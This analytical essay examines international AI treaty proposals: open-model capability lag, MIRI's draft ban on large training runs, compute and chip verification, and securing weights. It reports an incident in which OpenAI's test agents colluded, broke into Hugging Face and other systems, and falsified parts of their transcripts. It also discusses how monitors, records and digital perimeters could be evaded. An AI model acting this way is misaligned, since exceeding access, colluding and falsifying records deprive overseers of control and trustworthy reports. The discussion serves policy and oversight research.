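AISI summarises its results as a lag of 4 to 7 months for the two models, which slightly understates V4-Pro's lag. On the simulated network, V4-Pro did worse than a closed model that was released seven months earlier and wasn't at the frontier even then. AISI treats the network results as weaker evidence because it has fewer networks than short tasks. The networks also lacked active defenders, so the results don't show how the models would do against a well-protected company.

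The institute warns that its figures cover only cyber abilities and should not be used to draw conclusions about others. This is a serious gap for an agreement that is also meant to prevent biological attacks, because the lag for biological abilities could be shorter or longer.

It's also unclear whether the cyber lag is shrinking. AISI had measured a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025, and its 2026 figure is shorter. But in April 2026 two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps AISI had ever seen, and AISI doesn't claim that open models will make similar ones. The later tests suggest that open models hadn't caught up by the autumn. Kimi K3 beat GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading US models, and Epoch AI's October figure for GLM-5.3 is at the upper end of AISI's range.

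Epoch AI's estimate that open models generally lag closed ones by four months is probably too low. It counts an open model as having caught up once the closed model's lead is no longer statistically significant. If the open model had to score higher, the average lag would be six months. Epoch AI adds that open models tend to do worse on private tests, which developers can't tune their models for, and that closed developers don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, finds that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks suggest. A general lag of six to eight months seems at least as plausible as four.

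### What the lag means for a rule about hosted services

Suppose a closed model first becomes able to carry out some dangerous kind of cyber attack in January, and its developer filters such requests perfectly. If open models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months, a model with the same ability would become available for anyone to download between May and August. An agreement that controlled only hosted services would delay attackers by those few months. The same would happen with each new ability, so the agreement would only ever protect against abilities that open models did not yet have.

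The delay gives defenders what AISI calls preparation time, in which those with access to the best closed models can find and fix weaknesses. But the fixes also have to reach users. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned Firefox security fixes into working attacks for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The fixes were already public, but users hadn't yet received them.

Slow tests may not fit into this window. The laboratory trial by Hong and colleagues took about eight months from start to results. If the lag in biology were similar to the lag in hacking, which nobody has shown, the public could download an equivalent model before a trial of the closed one had produced results.

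Some existing rules have this gap. The White House's voluntary framework reviews certain closed frontier models for cyber risk but reportedly doesn't cover open ones so far, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The Chinese draft does roughly the reverse, as it would restrict transfers of weights but not access through apps and websites.

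One weakness of a rule about publication is that every country with a leading open developer has to join, because a file published in one country is available in all of them. The security company CrowdStrike reports that hackers used DeepSeek's model against organisations in 14 countries (Ding and Anderson, *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*).

### The dispute over publishing weights

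People who want tests before publication argue mainly that a developer can't undo the release of a model's weights, whereas one that waits can still publish later. Transformer conceded that DeepSeek's V3.2 model was probably not dangerous and that there were few concrete examples of serious harm from the company's models. It still argued for testing, because some later model will cross a dangerous threshold and developers need to notice before they release it.

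Supporters of open weights point out that users can run a model without sending data to its developer, adapt it to their own work, and rely on it without fearing that the developer will change or retire it. Researchers can study its internal workings, as AISI itself does in some of its safety research. Outsiders can also check a developer's claims, as the tests by AISI, CAISI and Epoch AI show.

Supporters also worry that if the most capable models exist only as hosted services, a few companies and their governments will decide who may use them. OpenAI and Anthropic already require organisations to register before using their most capable models for security exploits, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. A hospital or small country that isn't registered can't use them for this purpose. Meinhardt and Nong (2025) note in *Beyond DeepSeek* that the spread of Chinese open models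 may change which countries have access to the technology and whom they rely on for it.

The best argument against withholding weights is that defenders need them too. Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's agents broke into its systems in July 2026. Its chief executive, Clem Delangue, told The Next Web a system that stops one attack can stop millions more. If a treaty had kept GLM-5.2 private, Hugging Face would have needed another company's permission to use a comparable model.

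Papadatos, who criticises open release in the same article, calls Delangue's claim overstated. He argues that attackers adapt faster because a ransomware gang can change its methods in a week and a hospital can't. Supporters of testing can add that a model can still be released after it is tested. Z.ai's two-week delay caused users very little inconvenience and let its security partners examine the model before criminals had it. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) argues for releasing models in tiers, with more openness as developers show that a model is safe. That would give vetted defenders and researchers early access and leave most models open.

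The case for a short compulsory test is stronger for an agreement against misuse, because a few weeks' delay is worth accepting to catch a mistake that nobody can correct later. It is harder to say what should happen when a model fails. Finding a flaw to fix it takes much the same skill as finding it to attack, so a strict limit on hacking ability could keep the best open models from defenders indefinitely. The concern about power would then be a much stronger objection than it is to a two-week delay.

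Some Chinese developers are trying to avoid that choice. Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it, and Moonshot did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, as Ding and Anderson report. Alibaba instead withheld the weights of its latest flagship. Weakened models may not stay weak if other people can easily train the skill back in. Z.ai's model page, *GLM-5.3*, gives some reason to doubt that they will. GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, and further training alone more than doubled its results on tests of exploiting security flaws. Most attackers lack Z.ai's expertise and chips, but a government would have them. A test before publication should therefore include a serious attempt to restore whatever the developer removed.

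## Preventing loss of control by halting large training runs

Testing a model before publication assumes that the developer can safely keep it during the test. That is reasonable when the danger comes from people who might download the model, but if the danger comes from the model itself, the test may be too late. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes stopping large training runs before they start.

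Four people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in Berkeley have written a complete draft treaty to keep anyone from building *superintelligence*, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at all cognitive tasks. For legal purposes, the draft defines it as an AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Inspectors could hardly test for that, so the parties would presume that a developer was trying to build superintelligence if it trained a model above the agreed limits without permission.

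The draft has five main parts:

- States would ban new training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP.
- Developers would need approval for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP. Inspectors would see the code and data and monitor the run, and developers could use only methods on an approved list.
- Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together, or linked together, outside a monitored site.
- Governments would search for the AI chips that already exist and track new ones from the factory.
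- States would restrict research that makes powerful AI cheaper to train or violations harder to detect.

The United States and China would run the agreement, each with a veto, and other countries would join later. An earlier version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It put a council of 15 states in charge, with most decisions made by majority. It also let a developer go ahead with a medium-sized run if it had reported the run and heard nothing for 30 days. Under the later draft, American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve such a run in writing. This requirement should reassure both governments, but either could use it to block the other's harmless projects.

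### Why the draft concentrates on training

Nobody can reliably predict how much training would produce a model that its developer can't control. Scher and colleagues therefore want the limit on training set well below any level they think dangerous, since there might be no clear warning before a dangerous model exists.

They also think that the job gets much harder once such a model exists. If a model could cause a catastrophe just by running, governments would have to control inference as well as training. Inspectors can check that nobody is training a new model by looking for one large job of a recognisable kind. But to check that an existing model isn't doing dangerous work, such as designing its successor, they need to know what every copy is working on, including those that handle private or classified material. Scher and Thiergart call this monitoring difficult because the verifier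 has to know about all inference. Scher and colleagues add that it could become impossible if models keep improving.

A ceiling on training is a strong means of prevention, but a FLOP count measures the size of a run and provides very little evidence of whether anyone could control the resulting model. Scher and colleagues accept that FLOP is only a proxy, and they set the ceiling low to allow for what they don't know. DeepSeek-V3, which they describe as close to the best models of August 2025, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so a ceiling of 10²⁴ FLOP would stop frontier development.

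Between 50 and 100 models had already exceeded the ceiling by the middle of 2025, and their owners could keep running them. Because many of the weights are public, Scher and colleagues propose a separate limit of 10²³ FLOP on further training of models that predate the agreement, rather than trying to recall those models.

A halt also has to cover nearly every country with the means to train such models. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but didn't enforce the rules elsewhere, someone else would probably catch up within a couple of years.

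### What 16 chips can do

The limit on chips exists to make the limit on training enforceable. At the working speed of 10¹⁵ useful operations a second for each H100, 16 chips perform 1.6 × 10¹⁶ operations a second. The times for the two thresholds are then:

10²² ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 625,000 seconds, or about a week

10²⁴ ÷ (1.6 × 10¹⁶) ≈ 62.5 million seconds, or about two years

Scher and colleagues get almost the same results, using assumptions about chip speed that they call realistic but optimistic. Somebody with 16 undeclared chips could reach the monitoring threshold in 7.3 days without any inspector knowing. A banned run would take two years, so few people would attempt it.

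Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists are unlikely to exceed the limit by accident. MIRI compares the limit to the cluster of a well-funded university laboratory. The book calls eight clearly safe, half the limit, and Scher and colleagues say the parties may have to lower the limit to that number.

The limit works less well for further training of older models. The same 16 chips would reach 10²³ FLOP in about 72 days, so a small group could break the rule on further training with hardware it never has to declare. Further training alone can add dangerous skills, as it did for GLM-5.3. Training a model normally takes several times as much memory as running it, which would restrict what the group could do. This gives some protection, but it would be better to set the two limits so that undeclared hardware could not easily break the training rule.

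A state might also divide its chips among many small sites. If 100 sites with 16 chips each could train one model together at full efficiency, they would reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about a week. The draft forbids this by counting chips that work on the same job as one cluster wherever they are, but inspectors still have to find them. Slow connections between distant sites make such training inefficient, but Scher and Thiergart expect distributed training to improve and list it among the main difficulties for verification.

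### Finding the chips and checking their use

Governments would start with the largest clusters, because these could exceed the ceiling fastest and are easiest to find. Scher and colleagues set a deadline for registering clusters of each size.

| H100-equivalents | Time to 10²² FLOP | Time to 10²⁴ FLOP | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 2 minutes | 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 17 minutes | 28 hours | Day 1 |
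| 1,000 | 3 hours | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 28 hours | 4 months | Day 100 |
| 16 | 7 days | 2 years | Year 2 |
| 1 | 4 months | 32 years | None |

Except for the very largest clusters, each deadline falls at about the time a cluster of that size could finish a banned run. The treaty text is stricter and gives states 120 days to find and consolidate every cluster above 16. Negotiators would have to choose between the two, and the two-year schedule seems more realistic for the smallest clusters.

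Satellites and electricity records help authorities find sites with 10,000 H100-equivalents or more. For smaller sites, authorities would rely on sales records, compulsory declarations, inspections and interviews with the people who build and cool data centres. They could also pay owners to hand over their chips, or pose as buyers on the black market. Owners of large sites could keep their chips where they are, and owners of small clusters could use theirs remotely after moving them to a monitored building.

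Scher and colleagues think intelligence agencies can probably locate data centres as small as about 10,000 H100-equivalents. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect real difficulty below 100. Koopmanschap and Barten are less hopeful about finding sites of 10,000. A hidden site of that size could finish a banned run in a little over a day, so present methods of finding hidden chips cannot guarantee compliance with the proposed ceiling.

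A higher ceiling on training computation would make undeclared clusters easier to find. If the parties allowed up to 10²⁶ FLOP and kept the rule that an undeclared cluster should need two years to reach the ceiling, the chip limit could rise from 16 to 1,600. But developers could then use more than 30 times the computation that went into DeepSeek-V3, and the agreement would no longer halt large training runs. The low ceiling therefore seems better for preventing loss of control, even though some small violations would go undetected. A state planning a secret project would still have to worry about informers, to whom the draft offers asylum.

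Once governments have found the chips, inspectors have to establish what the chips are doing. Inspectors would have continuous access to the sites, and owners would have to switch off any hardware that inspectors couldn't verify. One promising method relies on the fact that chips exchange much more data when they train a model together than when they run one. Scher and Thiergart describe groups of 128 chips with fast links inside each group and slow links to everything else. The slow links could carry text to customers but would be too slow for the updates that chips exchange during training.

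This would prevent a run across a whole data centre, but a single group of 128 chips could still reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about 90 days at the working speed. Inspectors would need smaller groups or further checks to enforce a ceiling that low. A group of 16 chips would take two years to reach it and would have just enough memory to hold a trillion-parameter model.

### How better methods weaken the limits

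The draft's limits are fixed numbers, but developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation. Scher and colleagues rely on a 2024 study by Ho and colleagues, who found that the computation needed falls about threefold a year. If that continues, an ability that takes 10²⁴ FLOP today will take 10²² after:

log 100 ÷ log 3 ≈ 4.2 years

If the computation needed to train the model fell sixfold a year, then in about 2.6 years someone could train it in a week on 16 undeclared chips without breaking any rule.

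The parties could respond by lowering the limits, but only for a few years. At the threefold rate, the chip limit would have to fall from 16 H100s to about 5 after one year, fewer than 2 after two, and about 0.6 after three. MIRI estimates that an H100 has 3 to 10 times the capacity of most consumer hardware, so inspectors would have to monitor ordinary home computers after roughly three and a half to four and a half years. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could do this and consider it morally undesirable.

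Better methods also increase what developers can achieve with approved runs. After about two years at the threefold rate, a run of 10²⁴ FLOP would produce a model that takes 10²⁵ FLOP to train today, a level GPT-4 was the first to exceed. The treaty's technical body would test models from approved runs to detect such gains, and its director could lower the thresholds immediately. The lower thresholds would lapse after 30 days unless the American and Chinese governments both agreed to keep them, so either government could restore the old limits by refusing.

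The threefold rate is far from certain. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, a forum post revised in February 2026, compares three similar figures. Epoch AI's halving time of about eight months works out to 2.8-fold a year, Dario Amodei of Anthropic guessed about fourfold, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates about threefold. The last figure is for inference, and is based on the falling price of running open-weight models, excluding the effect of cheaper hardware. It therefore only indirectly supports an estimate about training.

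Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a wider range, estimating that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls severalfold each year, and possibly tenfold or more. Changing some statistical assumptions could shift certain estimates nearly tenfold.

Part of the difficulty is that researchers have few models to compare. One method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) is to look for a newer model that matches an older one but took less computation to train. If two such models came out a month apart and the newer one needed a fifth of the computation, extending the trend for a year would give an improvement of 5¹², or about 240 million times. The paper warns that a careless analysis could produce this figure.

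The highest estimates are for *catch-up* progress, the fall in the compute that later developers need to reach an ability others already have. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) examines models from 2023 to 2025 and estimates that this compute falls 16-fold to 60-fold each year. The estimate includes gains from post-training, the further training that follows a model's main run, whereas Ho and colleagues concentrated on the main run. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post considered the result an overestimate but found 16-fold to 26-fold roughly reasonable for the compute needed to reach a given benchmark score.

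| Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for 10²⁴ to become 10²² |
|---|---|
| 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| 10-fold | 2 years |
| 16-fold | 1.7 years |
| 60-fold | 1.1 years |

The catch-up figures may be too pessimistic about a halt. Later developers can learn from their rivals' stronger models, for instance by training on those models' answers, but if everyone stopped at the frontier, nobody would have a more dangerous model to learn from. The figures still suggest how quickly small developers could match the best existing models.

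Progress may also be slower at the scales the draft allows. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* gives the example of a method that doubles efficiency in a run of 10¹⁵ FLOP and improves it a thousandfold in a run of 10²⁵. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most past gains to a few methods of this sort. An earlier estimate was that ten years of progress had raised efficiency 22,000-fold, but the gain in runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP might have been only 20-fold.

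If that is right, a ceiling on training would also help slow research, because researchers couldn't try new methods at the scale where the benefits appear. But it would be unwise to count on the 20-fold figure, because it describes runs a hundred million times smaller than the ceiling of 10²⁴.

Large gains may also come suddenly. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes 72% of the measured improvement, on a logarithmic scale, to replacing an older network design with the transformer, which today's language models use. Ho and colleagues estimated that the transformer reduced the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress in one step. Another such discovery could make the limits obsolete before the parties agree on new ones.

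### Restricting research

These calculations are the main reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimates that the computation used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. If methods also become three times as efficient each year, the combined effect is equivalent to a 15-fold annual increase in computation. A ceiling on training computation would end the fivefold growth but not the threefold improvement in efficiency.

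The draft restricts four kinds of research:

- better methods for training general-purpose AI
- ways to train a model across many scattered sites, or to stay below the thresholds
- improvements in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient chips

An international office would sort this work into research that governments must monitor and research that they must ban. Work on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or climate models, could continue.

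To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who used to work on the restricted subjects and track where they are employed. They could also place auditors inside some organisations. Scher and colleagues believe this is feasible because few people do the relevant work. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to the most advanced models. A wider definition would cover far more people, since about 70,000 attend the top AI conferences and millions have some basic technical knowledge.

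Inspectors could also check the code for a monitored run against the approved list of methods. An unfamiliar technique would be evidence that someone had been doing restricted research. But a team could try out its ideas in runs below 10²² FLOP, which nobody would inspect. Scher and colleagues concede that a project with only a few researchers and ordinary hardware might escape notice.

A weakness of the whole plan is that limits on chips remain useful only while algorithms improve slowly, and algorithms are much easier to hide than chips.

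The ban on research could help a lot even if many people broke it. If it reduced the yearly improvement in efficiency from threefold to 1.5-fold, the compute needed for an ability that requires 10²⁴ FLOP today would take more than 11 years to fall to 10²² FLOP, instead of 4.2.

Epoch AI points out that much of what researchers call algorithmic progress may come from better training data. The draft counts selecting and generating data among its methods, and inspectors would see the data for monitored runs. But companies and universities collect and clean data for many reasons, and an interviewer would find it hard to tell which of this work makes general-purpose AI more capable.

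Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea" but defend it as an unavoidable part of their plan. Precedents include American law that treats information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment somebody creates it, and an international centre set up in 1994 that kept former Soviet weapons scientists in peaceful jobs. Paying researchers to do other work may be more effective than threatening them, especially if the treaty has ended their careers.

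A system for tracking researchers and monitoring computers could outlast its purpose, and Scher and colleagues admit that a government might abuse it. They reply that uncontrolled development carries a greater danger of tyranny, because whoever built an obedient superintelligence could gain power that nobody could resist. This reply fits poorly with their view that developers are unlikely to learn how to control superintelligence in time. If they are right, a dictator is also unlikely to have an obedient one, whereas a government could abuse the monitoring system without any such breakthrough. Narrow legal powers and outside oversight, which they also recommend, are a better answer to the risk of abuse.

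### Whether the danger justifies a halt

The case for these restrictions depends on how likely superintelligence is to cause a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues believe that AI companies are not on track to solve *alignment*, the problem of making an AI reliably pursue the goals people intend. They don't fully defend this claim, but they point out that developers can't read a model's goals from its weights, and that today's models still deceive users and exploit loopholes in their tasks despite efforts to stop them.

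They then argue that readers needn't share their pessimism, because even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable. They cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents from leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, though most gave a lower figure. Respondents were judging AI that outperforms people at every task, so the survey doesn't show how much risk the next training run would add.

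The 10% argument also holds only if the halt would remove much of the danger without creating a comparable one. The draft would allow states, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb data centres being used to build superintelligence, even in countries that never joined. Scher and colleagues want this in writing because they think a clear threat would deter violations. A mistaken accusation between nuclear powers could start the kind of war that an agreement ought to prevent. The draft calls for credible evidence and a review, but the review would come after the attack.

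Some people might support a halt for other reasons. Scher and colleagues suggest it would also reduce misuse, mass unemployment and conflict between states. It would reduce misuse only of models that nobody has trained yet. The public could still download existing models and find better ways to use them.

### The cost of waiting

A halt would deprive people of any benefits of better models, perhaps including medical advances. Scher and colleagues acknowledge this loss, as well as costs to industry and investors, the end of the American lead in AI, and the risk that inspections would leak secrets. But they say people could keep using present models. Developers could also get permission for specialised systems such as self-driving cars, even above the ceiling.

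The burden of a halt depends on how long it lasts. Scher and colleagues want an agreement that could continue for decades, until researchers have a record of solving alignment problems and broadly agree that their methods work. They concede that a pause of about five years might greatly reduce the risk. They prefer to prepare for a longer one because nobody knows how difficult the problem is, and governments could end it early.

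Some may object that a short pause would be enough if AI could do the alignment research. Scher and colleagues accept that this might work if companies had a detailed plan and were much more careful than they are now. They doubt that it would, because an early model may be too weak to solve alignment, and a stronger one may be dangerous before it has solved it. This is a reason to be cautious about automated research, but it doesn't explain how human researchers would learn to align systems they aren't allowed to build. The draft lets the technical body approve larger runs for safety evaluations, and a long halt would probably have to rely heavily on that exception.

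The plan also keeps existing chips instead of destroying them, so that people can go on using them. Scher and colleagues admit that this would let a state that abandoned the agreement resume work sooner.

### When a model improves after training

The ceiling on training FLOP counts only computation that changes a model's weights, so it doesn't cover the computation a model does while answering. Since 2024, developers have also made models more capable by increasing this computation, for instance by having a model work through a problem at length or make several attempts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes these methods as a way to improve abilities after training.

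The training ceiling doesn't directly limit what an existing model can do with more time and more copies. A monitored data centre with 100,000 H100s performs about 8.6 × 10²⁴ operations a day at the working speed, so its owner could lawfully use more than eight times the ceiling for inference every day. Extra inference can improve a model only so far, and it can't replace training for every task.

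The draft only partly addresses this. Its definition of restricted training methods leaves out prompting and other techniques that don't change the weights, although the commentary says the research ban should include better algorithms for inference. The technical body would watch for new ways to get more capability from old models and could recommend stricter rules. Negotiators would need to decide whether a company may develop such techniques, since it could do so while appearing to serve its customers.

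Scher and colleagues concede that heavier use of inference is an early sign that their approach could become inadequate. They still judged in 2025 that the agreement would probably be sufficient if governments adopted it soon, and they repeated the claim when a conference published the paper in July 2026. That judgment rests on their view in August 2025 that existing models weren't obviously able to contribute much to building superintelligence just by running. If governments waited until models could do that research, a ban on large training runs would no longer be enough, and the agreement would have to control inference from the start.

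## Weights and internal use as sources of loss of control

A ban on new training runs leaves developers free to use the models they already have, including those that nobody outside the company has seen. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing internally broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. This is an unusually well-documented case of a model doing damage during internal use.

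### The break-in at Hugging Face

According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents were taking part in tests of hacking ability. OpenAI runs these tests to learn what a model can do and which safeguards it will need, so the agents had fewer safeguards than the company's public products. A research model that OpenAI never intended to release carried out most of the attack. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model of similar size, played a smaller part.

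OpenAI let three outsiders investigate. Two were from METR, which measures what AI models can do, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies AI safety. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, report that the tests involved tens of thousands of agents. Each agent was supposed to work in isolation, but about 1,200 made contact with one another and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

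The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained some private data and login details for the company's messaging system. They also broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud platform. The following week, they gained full control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says none of this affected its customers' data or its products.

OpenAI was late to discover that its own agents had attacked Hugging Face. An internal team had seen agents reach the internet without permission in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem in early July didn't know how much the agents were communicating. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that OpenAI had missed several such signs. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but OpenAI's own alarm didn't go off until 19 July,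 and the company traced the attack to its agents the next day.

A rule on public deployment would not have applied to the main model, since OpenAI had no plan to deploy it. A duty to test models before release wouldn't have helped either, because the agents did the damage during such a test. This duty could even add to the danger, because inspectors want to know what a model can do without its filters, so more developers would have to run their models without them. An agreement that requires these tests should also set conditions for how developers contain them.

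A cap on training compute would have prevented the incident only if it had been very low. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would almost certainly have ruled out both models, since dozens of older models already exceeded it. A higher cap would have allowed both, and an inspector could not have told from their training compute which one was more dangerous.

The software around a model also affects its behavior. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the infrastructure around it. The rate of attacks could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with ChatGPT's instructions and surrounding software. These don't change the weights, so the FLOP count is the same in both cases. This is OpenAI's own measurement. If participation in the attack had fallen a hundredfold, about seven of the 700 agents would still have joined.

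The incident was also limited as an example of loss of control. OpenAI had lost track of what its agents were doing, which is serious, but it began shutting down the tests once it noticed the problem. Nothing suggests that the agents could have prevented the shutdown.

### Checking what developers do internally

Internal use is highly relevant to an agreement to prevent loss of control because developers run their newest models, with their newest capabilities, internally first. These models sometimes have fewer safeguards than the versions customers get, and have access to the company's own systems. Internal use is also hard for outsiders to observe because they have no service to test.

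Cooperation from the developer would help, but the developer may not know the facts either. In early July, OpenAI could have declared in good faith that its agents were isolated from one another, and it would have been wrong. The four subgoals that Baker and colleagues propose mainly guard against a prover that lies, rather than honest mistakes like this one.

Complete records would let an inspector discover this afterwards. If the tests involved 30,000 agents, the 700 attackers would be 2.3% of them, and a random sample of 130 transcripts would have a 95% chance of including at least one from an attacker. But the agents can tamper with the records. Wijk and colleagues evaluated transcripts and found that agents had falsified parts of about 7% of them, although all the changes the researchers found were small. So the developer would need to keep a second record on a system that the agents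 can't reach.

To prevent harm, someone has to notice the problem while the agents are still running. OpenAI now requires an automatic monitor to read the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the company trains or tests that model with access to tools. For its stronger Astra models, the requirement covers all use with tools. When the monitor raises one of the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert was false.

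A treaty could adopt rules like these. An inspector could check the monitor much as they would check the filters on a public service, and could also compare when alerts and pauses occurred. The rules and checks don't depend on the model's size or on whether the developer plans to release it.

The monitor is less certain to catch the next incident. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) adds that the safeguards in its products would also have recognised the behaviour as unsafe. Both claims concern an incident that the company had already studied in detail. The monitor also depends on models reasoning openly about their intentions. Wijk and colleagues saw agents show interest in falsifying the record of their actions but not of their reasoning,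 though a later model might try to falsify both.

Another possibility is to train the models to refuse. Scher and Thiergart suggest that states could agree on principles for their AI systems to follow, such as never helping to violate an international agreement. In 2024 they thought this was probably feasible for the systems of the time, given a few years of research, but perhaps extremely difficult for later ones. At Hugging Face, some agents declined to take part because they considered the attack wrong, but about 700 joined. Refusals could therefore support outside controls but couldn't replace them.

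### Why inspectors can't count copies

After the incident, OpenAI quarantined the research model's weights. A quarantine works only if the company knows where every copy is. If a copy is stolen, the developer can no longer switch the model off everywhere, and whoever has the copy can run it without monitoring. The thief could be a foreign intelligence service or an employee. It could also be the model itself, if its agents gained the kind of access to a system storing weights that they had to OpenAI's research cluster.

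A verifier would like to know how many copies of a model's weights exist, where they are and who can run them. The first two are easy to establish for physical objects. If a site declares 10,000 chips and inspectors find 9,990, ten are missing. But copying weights leaves the original file unchanged, so inspectors would find nothing missing. Copying is also fast, since a 1-terabyte model takes about 13 minutes to transfer over a 10-gigabit-per-second connection.

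Harack and colleagues explain why inspectors can account for chips better than for copies of a model's weights. Total computing power is finite, so the more of it a state accounts for, the less remains for secret work. The number of copies has no such limit, so a developer that shows inspectors 50 genuine copies could still be hiding none or a thousand.

Verifiers can instead monitor the points through which a copy of the weights would have to leave a data centre. Harack and colleagues describe a *digital perimeter*, a boundary around the data centre that no data can cross without the verifier noticing. In the simplest version, the site has no outside connection and couriers carry encrypted files in and out. Alternatively, devices that both sides have inspected could record all network traffic.

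Slow connections would also make weights harder to steal. At 1 megabit a second, copying out the same terabyte would take about three months, although the connection could still carry about 20,000 words of text a second. The slow links proposed for enforcing a ceiling on training could therefore protect weights as well, though the owner would need another way to load new models onto the chips.

A developer could get weights past the perimeter by hiding pieces of them in data that looks like ordinary output. Many useful agents also need the internet, which gives data a regular way in and out. Harack and colleagues warn that such outside tools could create verification problems that nobody can resolve. An agreement could at least require a closed site for tests of dangerous abilities, and a developer would lose little by accepting that.

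### Locking the weights

If inspectors can't count copies of a model's weights, an agreement could try to make stray copies useless by encrypting them. Confidential computing already offers a way to do this, using chips that each contain a secret key from the factory. A chip uses its key to prove which code it is running. The owner of the weights sends the decryption key only to a chip that passes this check, and the weights are readable only inside the protected system. If an agreement restricted decryption to monitored chips, as Baker and colleagues suggest, a thief would need one of those chips as well as the file.

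Harack and colleagues also consider locking a model permanently to one device, such as a drone. Tiny irregularities in the casing around the chip would generate the key, so opening the casing would destroy the key. A fuse would stop the owner from installing another model. This design would rule out software updates, and ordinary wear might deform the casing and disable the device.

With either method, a developer who trained the model in readable form could keep a copy from before the encryption. Harack and colleagues propose *two-key encryption* to close this gap:

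1. The developer and the verifier each supply a key to the hardware that controls what leaves the training cluster.
2. When training ends, the hardware encrypts the weights with both keys before they can leave.
3. The encrypted file goes to a neutral data centre, which runs the agreed tests without showing the weights to either side.
4. If the model passes, the verifier gives the developer the missing decryption key. The developer can then unlock its own copy, and the verifier never receives readable weights.

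The developer can't use the finished model, even internally, until the tests are complete. That makes the scheme much more useful against loss of control than a test before public release. It also gives the developer a strong reason to cooperate, because the verifier can withhold the key until it has an explanation for any inconsistent results.

But the lock would let a rival withhold a state's most expensive model. Harack and colleagues expect that if the agreement collapsed during a dispute, the developer would have to train the model again. Governments would probably accept such a lock only if the tests had a deadline and an arbiter could order the key's release.

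A model can also act on other systems before there is a finished weights file to encrypt, because developers now train models partly by letting them carry out tasks with tools. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet without permission on 26 May, during a training run. Two-key encryption would therefore also need a secure perimeter around the training cluster.

The hardware also has to distinguish weights from the other data leaving the cluster, since answers to customers must remain readable. It can't stop someone from using a large number of those answers to reconstruct a similar model. Once the developer has both keys, it can make any number of readable copies of the weights, unless the agreement also ties them to monitored chips.

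### Registering models and securing data centres

A less intrusive proposal is a *model registry*, a database that records who made each model, which tests it passed and how much computation went into it and any earlier models it builds on. Each entry contains a fingerprint, a short code computed from the model's weights. An inspector who finds a model can calculate its fingerprint and look for a match. But even slight further training changes the fingerprint, so a thief could easily keep a stolen model from matching its entry. Inspectors also can't use the registry to discover a model that its developer never registered.

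Harack and colleagues suggest linking the registry to the chips that developers declare. The verifier would send every declared chip a puzzle that the chip could answer in time only if the registered model were already in its memory. Loading a model takes at least several seconds, so a time limit of about 50 milliseconds would leave no time to swap models. Sending the puzzle to all the chips at once would prevent one chip from answering for another. This could show what the declared chips were running, but it would not detect copies on undeclared chips.

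A 2024 RAND report on securing model weights, by Nevo and colleagues, defines five levels of protection against theft, based on which attackers a developer could keep out. The attackers range from amateurs at the lowest level to the most capable states running top-priority operations at the highest. A treaty could require a certain level for certain models, and inspectors could check the measures for that level, such as limits on who may enter the site and which accounts can read the weights.

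The levels measure defences, which are only a proxy for what a verifier wants to know. A well-defended site may already have lost a copy of the weights. Strong defences also don't stop the developer's own government from secretly copying them. An agent works inside the defences, with accounts and tools the developer gave it, so guarding against it has to resemble guarding against a disloyal employee.

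The table shows how far each method had come in mid-2025, on the assessment of Harack and colleagues.

| Method | What it could establish | State of development |
|---|---|---|
| Encryption tied to data-centre chips | Who can run the weights | Available in recent Nvidia chips, but the H100 generation isn't designed to resist sophisticated physical attacks |
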